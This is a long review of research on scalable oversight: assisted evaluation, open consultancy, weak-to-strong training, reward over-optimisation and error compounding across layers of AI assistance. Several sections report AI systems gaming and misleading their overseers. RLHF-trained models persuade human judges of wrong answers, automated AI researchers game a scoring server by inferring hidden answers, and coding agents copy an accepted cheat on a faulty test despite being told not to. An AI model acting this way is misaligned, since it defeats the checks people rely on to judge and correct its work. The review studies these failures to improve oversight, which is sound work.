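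Finding no contradiction is good evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. A long argument for a wrong answer usually contains many true statements. If GPT-4 describes a disease correctly but recommends the wrong operation, a participant could spend twenty minutes confirming the description and become more confident in the recommendation. The first wave of Study 2 may even have encouraged this by instructing participants who finished early to spend the remaining time verifying specific claims in the AI's answer.

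Another possible explanation is that easily found sources are misleading on the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, so people could have read those sources fairly and still become more confident. The ten people who researched the questions without an AI answer are too few to settle this.

Asking people for their own view first is a common remedy for both biases. One of Bowman and colleagues' participants did something similar by asking the assistant for separate facts before asking for the answer, and wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". Recchia and colleagues collected people's own answers first in both studies, but this did not prevent the problem. Perhaps a first impression offers little protection when its accuracy is close to chance.

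A model's answer might influence evaluators even if they never see it. Recchia and colleagues worry about what they call implicit consultancy, in which people can guess what the model would say. Someone deciding whether a capable model is trustworthy may expect the answer to be yes before looking at any evidence, and their employer may hope it is.

### Why open consultancy is hard to beat

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and a judge decides whether to believe it. Usually they assign the model an answer to defend, which is correct half the time, so a judge who always believes the model scores 50 per cent. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend. A judge who always believed GPT-4 in Study 2 would have scored 75 per cent. An oversight method that gets judges to 70 per cent would beat the first baseline but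 not the second.

The open version is also closer to ordinary life. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. As a safeguard, the paper proposes accepting an answer only if it passes specific checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through.

Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), which introduced the term, describes a stricter test. The model chooses a side and justifies it, a judge estimates the probability that the model is right, and training uses that probability as the reward. If the best argument for the truth is more convincing than the best argument for the falsehood, the model gets a higher reward for telling the truth, even if it would otherwise mislead. Roger points out that ordinary training on human feedback is similar, since a reward model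 tends to give convincing justifications higher scores.

The condition about convincing arguments is the weak point. A commenter on the post noted that a layperson might accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and an equally plausible proof that it is irrational. A misleading model could then defend the false answer every time, whereas assigning sides at random would make it defend the truth half the time. Roger replied that if people know they can't tell the arguments apart, they should toss a coin instead of consulting the model. He also accepted that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable systems.

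Recchia and colleagues used an easier version of the test because they had not trained their models to persuade. Neither of their interventions clearly passed it, and they knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method had. The law students in the court study did slightly better than their assistant, but that may have been chance. Shi and colleagues likewise note that CriticGPT improved individual people's work, but the human-AI team did no better than the model alone.

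This may reflect a broader pattern. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together usually beat either alone when the people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

Beating open consultancy shouldn't be the only test, though. A judge who is only as accurate as the model may still catch some of its dangerous mistakes, whereas a judge who copies the model's answers catches none.

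### How far the negative results reach

The guidelines in Study 2 were poor. For each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, a specialist judged which of the six guidelines would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. On average, only 39 per cent would, rising to 55 per cent among those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Each set had at least one useful guideline, but participants couldn't tell which it was, and many of the guidelines would have taken a long time to follow up. So the experiment is better evidence against these guidelines than against research guidance in general.

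Motivation may also have mattered. In the first wave of 67 people, those with guidelines scored significantly worse than those without, at 72 per cent against 74. In the second wave of 39, the researchers paid $15 for each right answer and let people stop early or continue past 20 minutes. The disadvantage disappeared, although it would also have been harder to detect in the smaller group. Confidence in wrong answers still rose after research.

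Both models are now old, and the version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023. A current model would probably write better guidelines. It would also be right more often, so people would find it harder to do better than they would by copying its answers, and it would argue more fluently when wrong, so its mistakes would be harder to notice. The experiments can't show whether the better guidelines would outweigh these difficulties.

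Two-option questions differ from most work that people need to judge. They make some judgments easier, because rejecting the wrong option identifies the right one. But they don't measure partial success. A reviewer who finds one serious flaw in the hospital plan has done something valuable even without judging the rest, but these studies would not count it.

Recchia and colleagues say their results are limited to simple methods and reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They did not test multi-round debates or expert judges, who might find the answers much easier to check.

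### A positive result from 2026

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports a sandwiching study in which help clearly worked. The non-expert user wants a website but can't write a professional specification for it. An AI system breaks the job into small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system updates its remaining questions after each decision, and a model writes the specification at the end.

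The researchers took 37 real websites and treated a detailed description of each as the user's hidden requirements. They scored each specification by the share of those requirements it met.

| Model writing the specification | Without asking the user | After free conversation | After guided choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
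| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

Zhou and colleagues highlight that guided choices improved Gemini's specifications by 54 per cent over free conversation. But free conversation made those specifications worse than asking nothing did. Compared with asking nothing, guided choices improved them by 19 per cent. With Claude the gain was only about two points, while with GPT-5 it was large in both comparisons.

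In most of this study, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, played the non-expert and could read the full list of hidden requirements. A third model did the scoring. One human non-expert worked through ten cases, and those specifications also improved as the person answered more questions.

This task differs from the ones Recchia and colleagues' participants failed at. Users here have information about what they want that the model lacks, and the system gives them an easy way to express it. As with the exam questions, the users' knowledge complements the model's. This kind of complementary knowledge should last longer, since a model can surpass its users in law but still needs them to specify which website they want. The study does not show that users would notice if the model got a technical fact wrong.

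Unlike Bowman and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues also used the non-expert's responses to train a model, as Cotra's design originally required. They penalised a question-asking model for each question that the simulated user didn't care about. This raised the average score from 52.7 to 53.6 per cent. Adding a reward from an evaluator that knew the hidden requirements raised it to 55.9 per cent, but that brings the expert into the training, which the design forbids.

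They warn that this method could compound mistakes. Because each answer shapes the questions that follow, the system may amplify an early misunderstanding and settle firmly on the wrong goal. For example, a user who clicks the wrong option on the first screen might spend the rest of the session making careful choices about a website they didn't want.

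## How judging errors pass into the models trained on them

A labeler's wrong verdict goes into the training of another model, whereas a user who clicks the wrong option just gets one website they didn't want. The model may repeat the labeler's mistake, or start to produce more outputs that labelers are likely to misjudge in the same way. It may also not learn the mistake, if the other labels and its earlier training favor the correct verdict.

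### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured how much of a judge's error a model inherits. In their experiments at OpenAI, a small language model stood in for the human judge. They trained it on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. This is weak-to-strong training. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is:

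PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Each term is an accuracy. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's accuracy.

One of their smaller experiments used AlexNet, an old image classifier that labelled photographs with 56.6 per cent accuracy. A stronger vision model reached 64.2 per cent when trained on those labels and 74.9 per cent when trained on correct ones. The student therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points over its teacher, a PGR of about 0.42. Its error rate was also lower than its teacher's, at 35.8 per cent compared with 43.4, an error ratio of 0.82.

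The student disagreed with its teacher without being trained to. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model already represents the task well from its earlier training, so even faulty labels are enough to make it use that representation. In their main experiments, with models from the GPT-4 family, training on faulty labels worked much better for some tasks than for others.

| Task | PGR | Effect of a larger student |
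|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often over 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, over 0.4 when the gap was small | PGR fell |
| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | Usually about 0.1, almost never over 0.2 | PGR stayed low |

The preference task matters most for assisted evaluation because it is the task reward models perform. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a PGR of 0.1 means the student is right 62 per cent of the time. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to models that surpass people.

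A high PGR doesn't always mean a good student, because PGR also depends on the ceiling. A smaller vision model that learned from AlexNet recovered 58 per cent of its gap but was only 60.7 per cent accurate.

### Which mistakes a student copies

Suppose a labeler judges many hospital plans and gets 20 per cent of them wrong at random. Among any 25 similar plans, about 20 will have the right label. A student model that learns to give similar plans the same verdict will follow the majority, which will be wrong in fewer than one in a thousand such groups. Now suppose the labeler still gets 20 per cent wrong, but every error is the approval of a plan that lacks a backup, and the labeler approves all such plans. Any 25 similar plans without a backup will then all have the same wrong label, and the student will learn that backups don't matter.

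Burns and colleagues tested this contrast on science questions. When they flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the labels came from a simpler model whose answers the student could reproduce exactly, the student hardly improved on them. When they added random flips to the simpler model's labels, the student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it was about as accurate as the simpler model.

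In a more extreme test, every question included the teacher's opinion, so the student could copy it without effort. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. This is a reason to doubt the better results in the table. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to imitate. Human mistakes may be much easier to imitate for a model trained on vast amounts of human writing.

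Students also tended to learn the task before they learned the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have added about 5 percentage points to the PGR on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks, but the researchers could find the peak only by using the correct answers.

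Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave conditions under which a student corrects its teacher. Wrongly labelled examples must have many correctly labelled neighbours, meaning similar examples with the same true answer. The student must also usually give neighbours the same answer. If it copied the teacher's mistake on one example, it would get many of the neighbours wrong too, and fit its training labels worse than if it had ignored the mistake. The argument fails if the teacher mislabels a whole neighbourhood, as with the plans that lack a backup.

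Whether a student model copies its teacher's mistakes also depends on how the student represents text. Lang and colleagues imagine a teacher that labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly, including its mistakes, but a student that starts from a representation of what whole sentences mean can do better than the rule.

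Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the point exact for a simple kind of student, one that keeps the part of its labels it can represent and discards the rest. Let I be the part of the teacher's squared error that the student can represent, F the part it can't, and A the error the student would make even with perfect labels. Then:

teacher's error = I + F

student's error = I + A

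The student improves on its teacher only if F is larger than A. In one of their examples, two sets of teachers both have an average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. They also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can settle in general which teacher is better for a given student, so someone has to supply at least a few correct answers.

For assisted evaluation, this means that more accurate labels don't guarantee a better model. An assistant that removes a labeler's random mistakes but adds a smaller number of consistent ones could raise label accuracy and still make the next model worse. This is a real possibility, because the mistakes of Shi and colleagues' raters became more like their assistant's after they saw its suggestions.

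The correction can be strong under favourable conditions. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* that, in a simplified network, the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter. They also identified conditions under which the student doesn't improve on the teacher. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier theories all assumed that the student had some advantage over the teacher: greater capacity, a stronger penalty on complicated solutions, or training that stopped before the student had absorbed the teacher's errors. A developer can't count on any of these advantages to correct the teacher's errors if those errors are simpler to learn than the task.

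### Smaller steps and better labels

Several small gaps between teacher and student might be safer than one large gap. Burns and colleagues tested this in chess by having a small model label puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for an even larger one, with two intermediate models before the largest. This raised the PGR, especially for the largest students. The gain was small in early trials on language tasks, and there was none on the preference task. This pattern makes sense because chess was the only setting where the PGR had fallen as the gap widened. The results are discouraging for recursive reward modelling, which also proceeds in steps and depends on judging preferences well.

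Another remedy, from Burns and colleagues, adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the labels. On the language tasks, when the gap between teacher and student was widest, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, and students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. The method can only work where the student's own predictions are right. When every question included the teacher's opinion, the same method recovered less than 5 per cent of the gap on average.

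Later methods try to identify which labels to trust. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to preference labels when the weak model is confident in them. Across four internet forums, a separate preference model favoured the trained students' answers over those of their starting versions 56.6 per cent of the time, compared with 55.8 per cent when the labels were unweighted. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns, however, that confidently wrong labels can completely destabilise a student's learning when it meets data unlike the teacher's.

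Researchers can also help the labeller instead of filtering the labels. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) has two models argue for and against a proposed answer to a science question over several rounds. A weak model reads their final explanations and labels the answer, and a stronger student model learns from the label.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal examined the labels in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. In three of five pairings of models, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when it heard only from the proposer. It rejected correct ones about as often. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, without further debate.

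The other two pairings showed no benefit. The critic was no better than the judge at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, and the judge did less checking itself when it had a critic's opinion to read. Elasky and colleagues did not train a student model on the improved labels, and neither did McAleese and colleagues in their work on CriticGPT, so the benefit to the next model remains an assumption.

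### AI researchers work on the problem

The largest recent gain came from AI systems acting as researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a place to run experiments, a shared forum and access to a server that scored their results. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with four billion. Both had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

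Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best result was a PGR (performance gap recovered) of 0.23. The AI researchers then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. In one of the four earlier methods, which resembled assisted evaluation, the strong model learned to write critiques that helped the weak teacher judge.

Several of their methods used the student's own knowledge to judge the labels. One trained only on the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the student already grouped similar examples, and reached 0.75. A method like this should remove scattered mistakes, but it would keep mistakes that match the student's groupings.

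The methods had uneven success elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second-best method made results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, accuracy rose by half a point, which could be due to chance.

The AI researchers also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others worked out some of the hidden correct answers from changes in their own scores. The human researchers had not predicted any of this, but they were able to detect and disqualify these entries because they had the correct answers and could inspect the methods. For work that nobody can judge, there would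 be no server to score the entries and no way to calculate the PGR.

### Training for approval

Rewarding a model for a judge's approval creates the same incentive, even if the model has no intention to cheat. Suppose a model gives right answers 50 per cent of the time, obviously wrong ones 40 per cent and convincing wrong ones 10 per cent. The judge accepts 90 per cent of the right answers, 5 per cent of the obviously wrong ones and 95 per cent of the convincing wrong ones. Each round of training makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

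| Rounds of training | Right answers | Answers the judge accepts | Wrong answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 23% |
| 1 | 80% | 88% | 79% |
| 2 | 82% | 91% | 94% |
| 30 | 50% | 93% | 95% |

The model improves at first, because training removes the obvious mistakes. After two rounds, almost all its remaining mistakes are convincing. These mistakes then slowly replace right answers, because the judge accepts them slightly more often than it accepts right answers. A developer who watched only the judge's approval rate would see it rise throughout.

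The judge is equally careful in every round, but its false acceptance rate climbs from 23 to 95 per cent because training changes which mistakes it has to judge. If it accepted only 85 per cent of the convincing mistakes, right answers would eventually dominate, but its false acceptance rate on the remaining mistakes would still climb to about 85 per cent. A rate measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of the rate afterwards.

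### True and measured reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, observed this rise and fall in language models. Human labels would have been too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n). As the smaller model's score increased, the true reward rose, levelled off and then fell, a decline known as reward over-optimisation.

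They found a simple formula for the true reward. Let d be the distance between the optimised model and the original, calculated as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two models' outputs differ. For best-of-n, the gain in true reward is approximately:

true reward = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces that rate. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the model is no better than when it started. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at a distance of 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 would lose a quarter of the gain reached at the peak. For reinforcement learning, β·log d replaces βd in the formula.

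Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less severe, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more, though the researchers tried only two sizes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a similar curve for methods that train a model directly on preferences, so the decline doesn't depend on having a separate reward model.

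Random errors in the reward can't easily explain the decline. Suppose the measured reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Any rise in measured reward then brings, on average, this fraction of it in true reward:

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every measured gain is real, so the true reward rises more slowly than the measured reward but never falls. When the true reward does fall, Gao and colleagues mainly blame outputs unlike any that the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

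Fresh labels on the new outputs should reduce this problem. Their formula for reinforcement learning predicts that spreading the same total distance over k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds βd·log k to the true reward. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay constant from round to round. New labels also correct only the reward model's mistakes, not the judge's. The judge in this experiment was right by definition, but a human judge who misses a flaw in the first round may well miss it again in the next.

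### Random and exploitable checking errors

More recent work on automatic checkers supports the distinction between random and systematic errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a threshold from a model much like the one behind the table of training rounds:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

If J is above zero, the model increasingly gives right answers, and the checker's errors mainly slow its progress. If J is below zero, it increasingly gives wrong ones. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best score on programming tests was 0.892 when the checker wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers at random at rates of 5 per cent each, and 0.869 when both rates were 30 per cent. That loss is small, though the results come mostly from single training runs.

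The judge in the table of training rounds starts with a J of 0.67 and still ends up with half its answers wrong, because it accepts one kind of mistake more readily than it accepts correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that the harm depends more on whether the model can find and reproduce a checker's error than on how often the checker errs. It also cautions that the evidence is strong only in a narrow set of settings.

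Wrongly rejecting good answers usually does less harm than accepting bad ones. In an experiment from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the checker rejected every answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task, though later than it otherwise would have. But if a checker rejects everything on one subject, the model gets no useful signal on that subject and can't improve.

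### Human judges before and after training

Gao and colleagues had no human judges, so they could not show whether an over-optimised model fools people or only its reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one model to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which.

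For the questions, the reward came from a reward model trained on human judgements, either of similar question-answering arguments or of general chatbot replies. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The results of this check agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another.

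| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Judges' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but people approved more of their answers, and the judges' error rate rose to 1.2 to 1.5 times its earlier level. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on items that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the rise.

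The judges did not get careless, either. When judging answers to questions, they used the full three minutes before and after the model's training. When judging programs, they had ten minutes and could run the code, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71 and 90 per cent of the judges, depending on the task and reward, still made more mistakes after the model was trained.

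The trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. Its wrong programs were harder to read, but they often passed every test the judges wrote, including tests not used in training. The model had learned something general about how people check programs.

The researchers also trained models with a reward for true correctness, to test whether reinforcement learning itself caused the problem. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong, so the cause was the flawed reward.

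This is the most direct evidence that training on judgements can make the next round of judging harder. It comes from small models with about seven billion parameters, two kinds of task, and judges who had limited time and no AI assistance. A good AI critic might have caught many of the convincing mistakes, but if its verdicts had shaped the reward, training would have favoured the mistakes that the critic and the person both missed. Planted bugs don't test for that, because nobody has optimised them to get past the critic.

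### Training models to be checkable

One answer to this problem is to reward models for work that a weaker judge can check. In prover-verifier training, developed by Kirchner and colleagues (2024), a large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, learns to tell right ones from wrong ones. The prover has to write solutions that the verifier will accept, sometimes correct and sometimes wrong. The verifier then trains on both kinds and the cycle repeats, so its training includes convincing mistakes that later judges would otherwise have to discover.

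In the example with three kinds of answer, this would lower the 95 per cent acceptance rate for convincing mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues used school mathematics problems and found that people working under time pressure also judged the helpful solutions more accurately as training went on. But they became worse at judging the deliberately wrong ones, so the method doesn't protect people from a model that is trying to mislead them.

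Training the verifier also requires knowing which solutions are right, which is easy for a sum and hard for a plan to move a hospital's records. Elasky and colleagues note that the method optimises for reasoning that is easy to follow, not for conclusions that are true.

Having an opponent point out a model's mistakes may reduce the advantage of convincing but wrong answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training models to debate each other on reading-comprehension questions made judges slightly more accurate. Training a single model to persuade the judge helped less, partly because the judge was easier to exploit when no opponent argued back.

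### How one accepted cheat spreads

A wrong verdict can change what other AI systems do even if nobody trains on it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents in total.

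In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record that showed everyone's code and whether the automatic tests had accepted or rejected it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. These agents all used the same OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

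The false acceptance mattered partly because agents seemed to take it as permission to cheat. When the record included the same cheat but added that an audit had reversed its acceptance, the share of agents who copied it fell from 96 to 68 per cent. But agents could also learn a working method from the record. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it.

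Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours and no work was marked as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where the honest agents gave no warnings, 11 per cent of the others were cheating in the first round after they could see its work, and 30 per cent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the figure after three rounds was 12 per cent. Warnings had much less effect in a separate team experiment where a cheat had been marked as accepted, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

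The habit did not always last. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39 per cent cheated. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

All of these agents had fixed weights, so the cheat was stored in the record, not in the models. Deleting it from the record might therefore be enough to stop it spreading, as long as nobody has yet trained another model on the accepted work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often such a chain would start by itself.

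## The arithmetic of errors over several levels of assistance

Errors can multiply even if no system copies another's mistakes, because each level combines many judgements from the level below. Suppose a reviewer splits the hospital plan into ten parts and has an assistant check each one. The reviewer can handle a plan too long for any single assistant, but has ten chances of receiving a wrong answer instead of one.

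Paul Christiano described this problem in 2016. He wanted to build a strong system by combining many copies of a weaker one, which he called capability amplification. A naive combination is less reliable than the individual copies, and if developers repeat the process several times, even a tiny failure rate can grow until failure is almost certain. He therefore proposed alternating capability amplification with reliability amplification, in which several copies do the same job and a vote filters out the occasional failure.

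### Combining parts and taking votes

Let ε be the chance that an assistant gets its part wrong. If one wrong part spoils the whole result, and the parts fail independently, a result built from N parts is wrong with probability:

1 − (1 − ε)^N

With ten parts and an ε of 1 per cent, the combined result has an error rate of 9.6 per cent, which is an error ratio of 9.6. If the next level combines ten such results, its error rate is 63 per cent.

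Now suppose three independent copies answer each part and the majority wins. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which happens with probability:

3ε² − 2ε³

An ε of 1 per cent falls to 0.03 per cent. If ten parts each get a vote of this kind, the error rate at the next level is:

1 − (1 − 3ε² + 2ε³)^10

Whether errors shrink or grow from one level to the next depends on the initial error rate. A rate of 1 per cent falls to about 0.3 per cent at the next level, while 5 per cent rises to about 7 per cent. The turning point, where the error ratio is one, is near 3.5 per cent. Voting roughly squares the error rate, which outweighs the tenfold increase from combining the parts only when the initial rate is below the turning point. With N parts the turning point is roughly 1/(3N), so splitting the work into 50 parts lowers it to about 0.7 per cent.

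These figures illustrate how errors compound and don't estimate the error rate of any real system. The assumption that one wrong part spoils everything fits Christiano's main worry, an assistant that acts against its users, better than ordinary mistakes. A reviewer can still judge the hospital plan correctly after getting a wrong answer about a heading.

The parts may not fail independently either. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives limits that hold whether or not they do. The error rate of the whole is at least that of its worst part and at most the sum of the parts' error rates. For ten parts with error rates of 1 per cent each, the whole has an error rate between 1 and 10 per cent.

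### Errors that hit every copy at once

Three copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a share c of each copy's errors hits all three at once, and the rest are independent. The vote is then wrong with probability:

cε + (1 − c)(3ε² − 2ε³)

Voting does not reduce the first term. Engineers call such events common-cause failures, and they call a model built on a share like c the beta-factor model. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, explains that these failures can defeat redundancy and traces the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. If each of ten backup components fails one time in 100, independently, all ten fail together once in 10²⁰ trials. If just 1 per cent of those failures have a common cause, all ten fail together about once in 10,000 trials.

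The table shows the error rate over three levels, each with ten parts and a vote among three copies. It assumes that c stays the same throughout.

| Starting error rate | Share of errors common to all copies (c) | After one level | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.30% | 0.03% | 0.0002% |
| 5% | 0 | 7.0% | 13% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.78% | 0.56% | 0.37% |
| 1% | 20% | 2.2% | 5.5% | 16% |

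When ε is small, the vote leaves an error rate of about cε, and combining ten parts multiplies that by ten, so the error ratio is about 10c. If c is above about 10 per cent, the error rate grows at every level, however low it starts. With a c of 20 per cent, an error rate that starts at one in 10,000 roughly doubles at each level and passes 1 per cent at the seventh.

Adding more copies removes only the independent errors. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a paper on when groups of AI agents help, uses the same model and finds that the error rate of a vote can't fall below the error rate of one copy multiplied by the correlation between copies. In its example, an error rate of 5.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.12 give a floor of about 0.7 per cent.

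In this model, c is the correlation between copies. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.56 among leading AI judges, far above the threshold of one in ten. This is a reason for concern but not a forecast, because the threshold assumes that the ten parts of a task fail independently. If the same blind spot spoiled all ten parts at once, the errors would be concentrated in a few tasks, and the error rate would rise much more slowly or even fall.

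The way votes pass from one level to the next also affects the error rate. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine workers who vote together with nine workers in three groups, where each group sends only its majority verdict to the top. If each worker is independently wrong 10 per cent of the time, the joint vote is wrong in about 0.09 per cent of cases and the grouped vote in about 0.23 per cent, because a bare verdict doesn't show whether the group split two to one. If the groups pass on their vote counts instead, the result is the same as the joint vote. But if something misleads the workers in 1 per cent of cases, so that each is wrong 90 per cent of the time in those cases, the overall error rates rise to 1.1 and 1.2 per cent, and the arrangement makes little difference.

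### Failures concentrated on particular inputs

A commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that it assumes a small chance of failure on every input. If an assistant is likely to fail on a particular question, taking a majority vote among copies makes a wrong answer even more likely. If three copies are each wrong 60 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 65 per cent of the time. If each is wrong 90 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 97 per cent of the time.

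An average error rate does not show this. One assistant might have a 1 per cent chance of error on every question, while another is always wrong on one question in 100 and right on the rest. Both have the same expected score on a test that asks each question once, but a majority vote of three answers from the same assistant cuts the first assistant's error rate to 0.03 per cent and leaves the second's at 1 per cent. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), the accuracy of a vote among many samples from one model approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. On the other questions, extra samples make the vote more likely to be wrong.

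The average error rate and the correlation between copies don't determine how much a vote can reduce errors. In the example from *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, the floor could be as high as 3.1 per cent with the same error rate and correlation. This would happen if the copies failed slightly more than half the time on about 3 per cent of questions and about 4 per cent of the time on the rest. With ten parts, the error rate at the next level would then be about 27 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent if the floor were 0.7 per cent.

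Using different models doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

Christiano treated bad inputs as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. The aim is to make it harder to find an input on which the system fails. He suggested breaking each input into small pieces, so that no single copy of the system sees a whole misleading argument, but later added that this could not work on its own. The problem is urgent for assisted evaluation because training a model for approval can make such inputs more common.

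### What a vote needs

In ordinary redundant computing, each problem has a single right answer, and every working copy produces it. But a request for advice may have many good answers. In Christiano's example, each copy picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, no procedure can reduce the error rate below 1 per cent.

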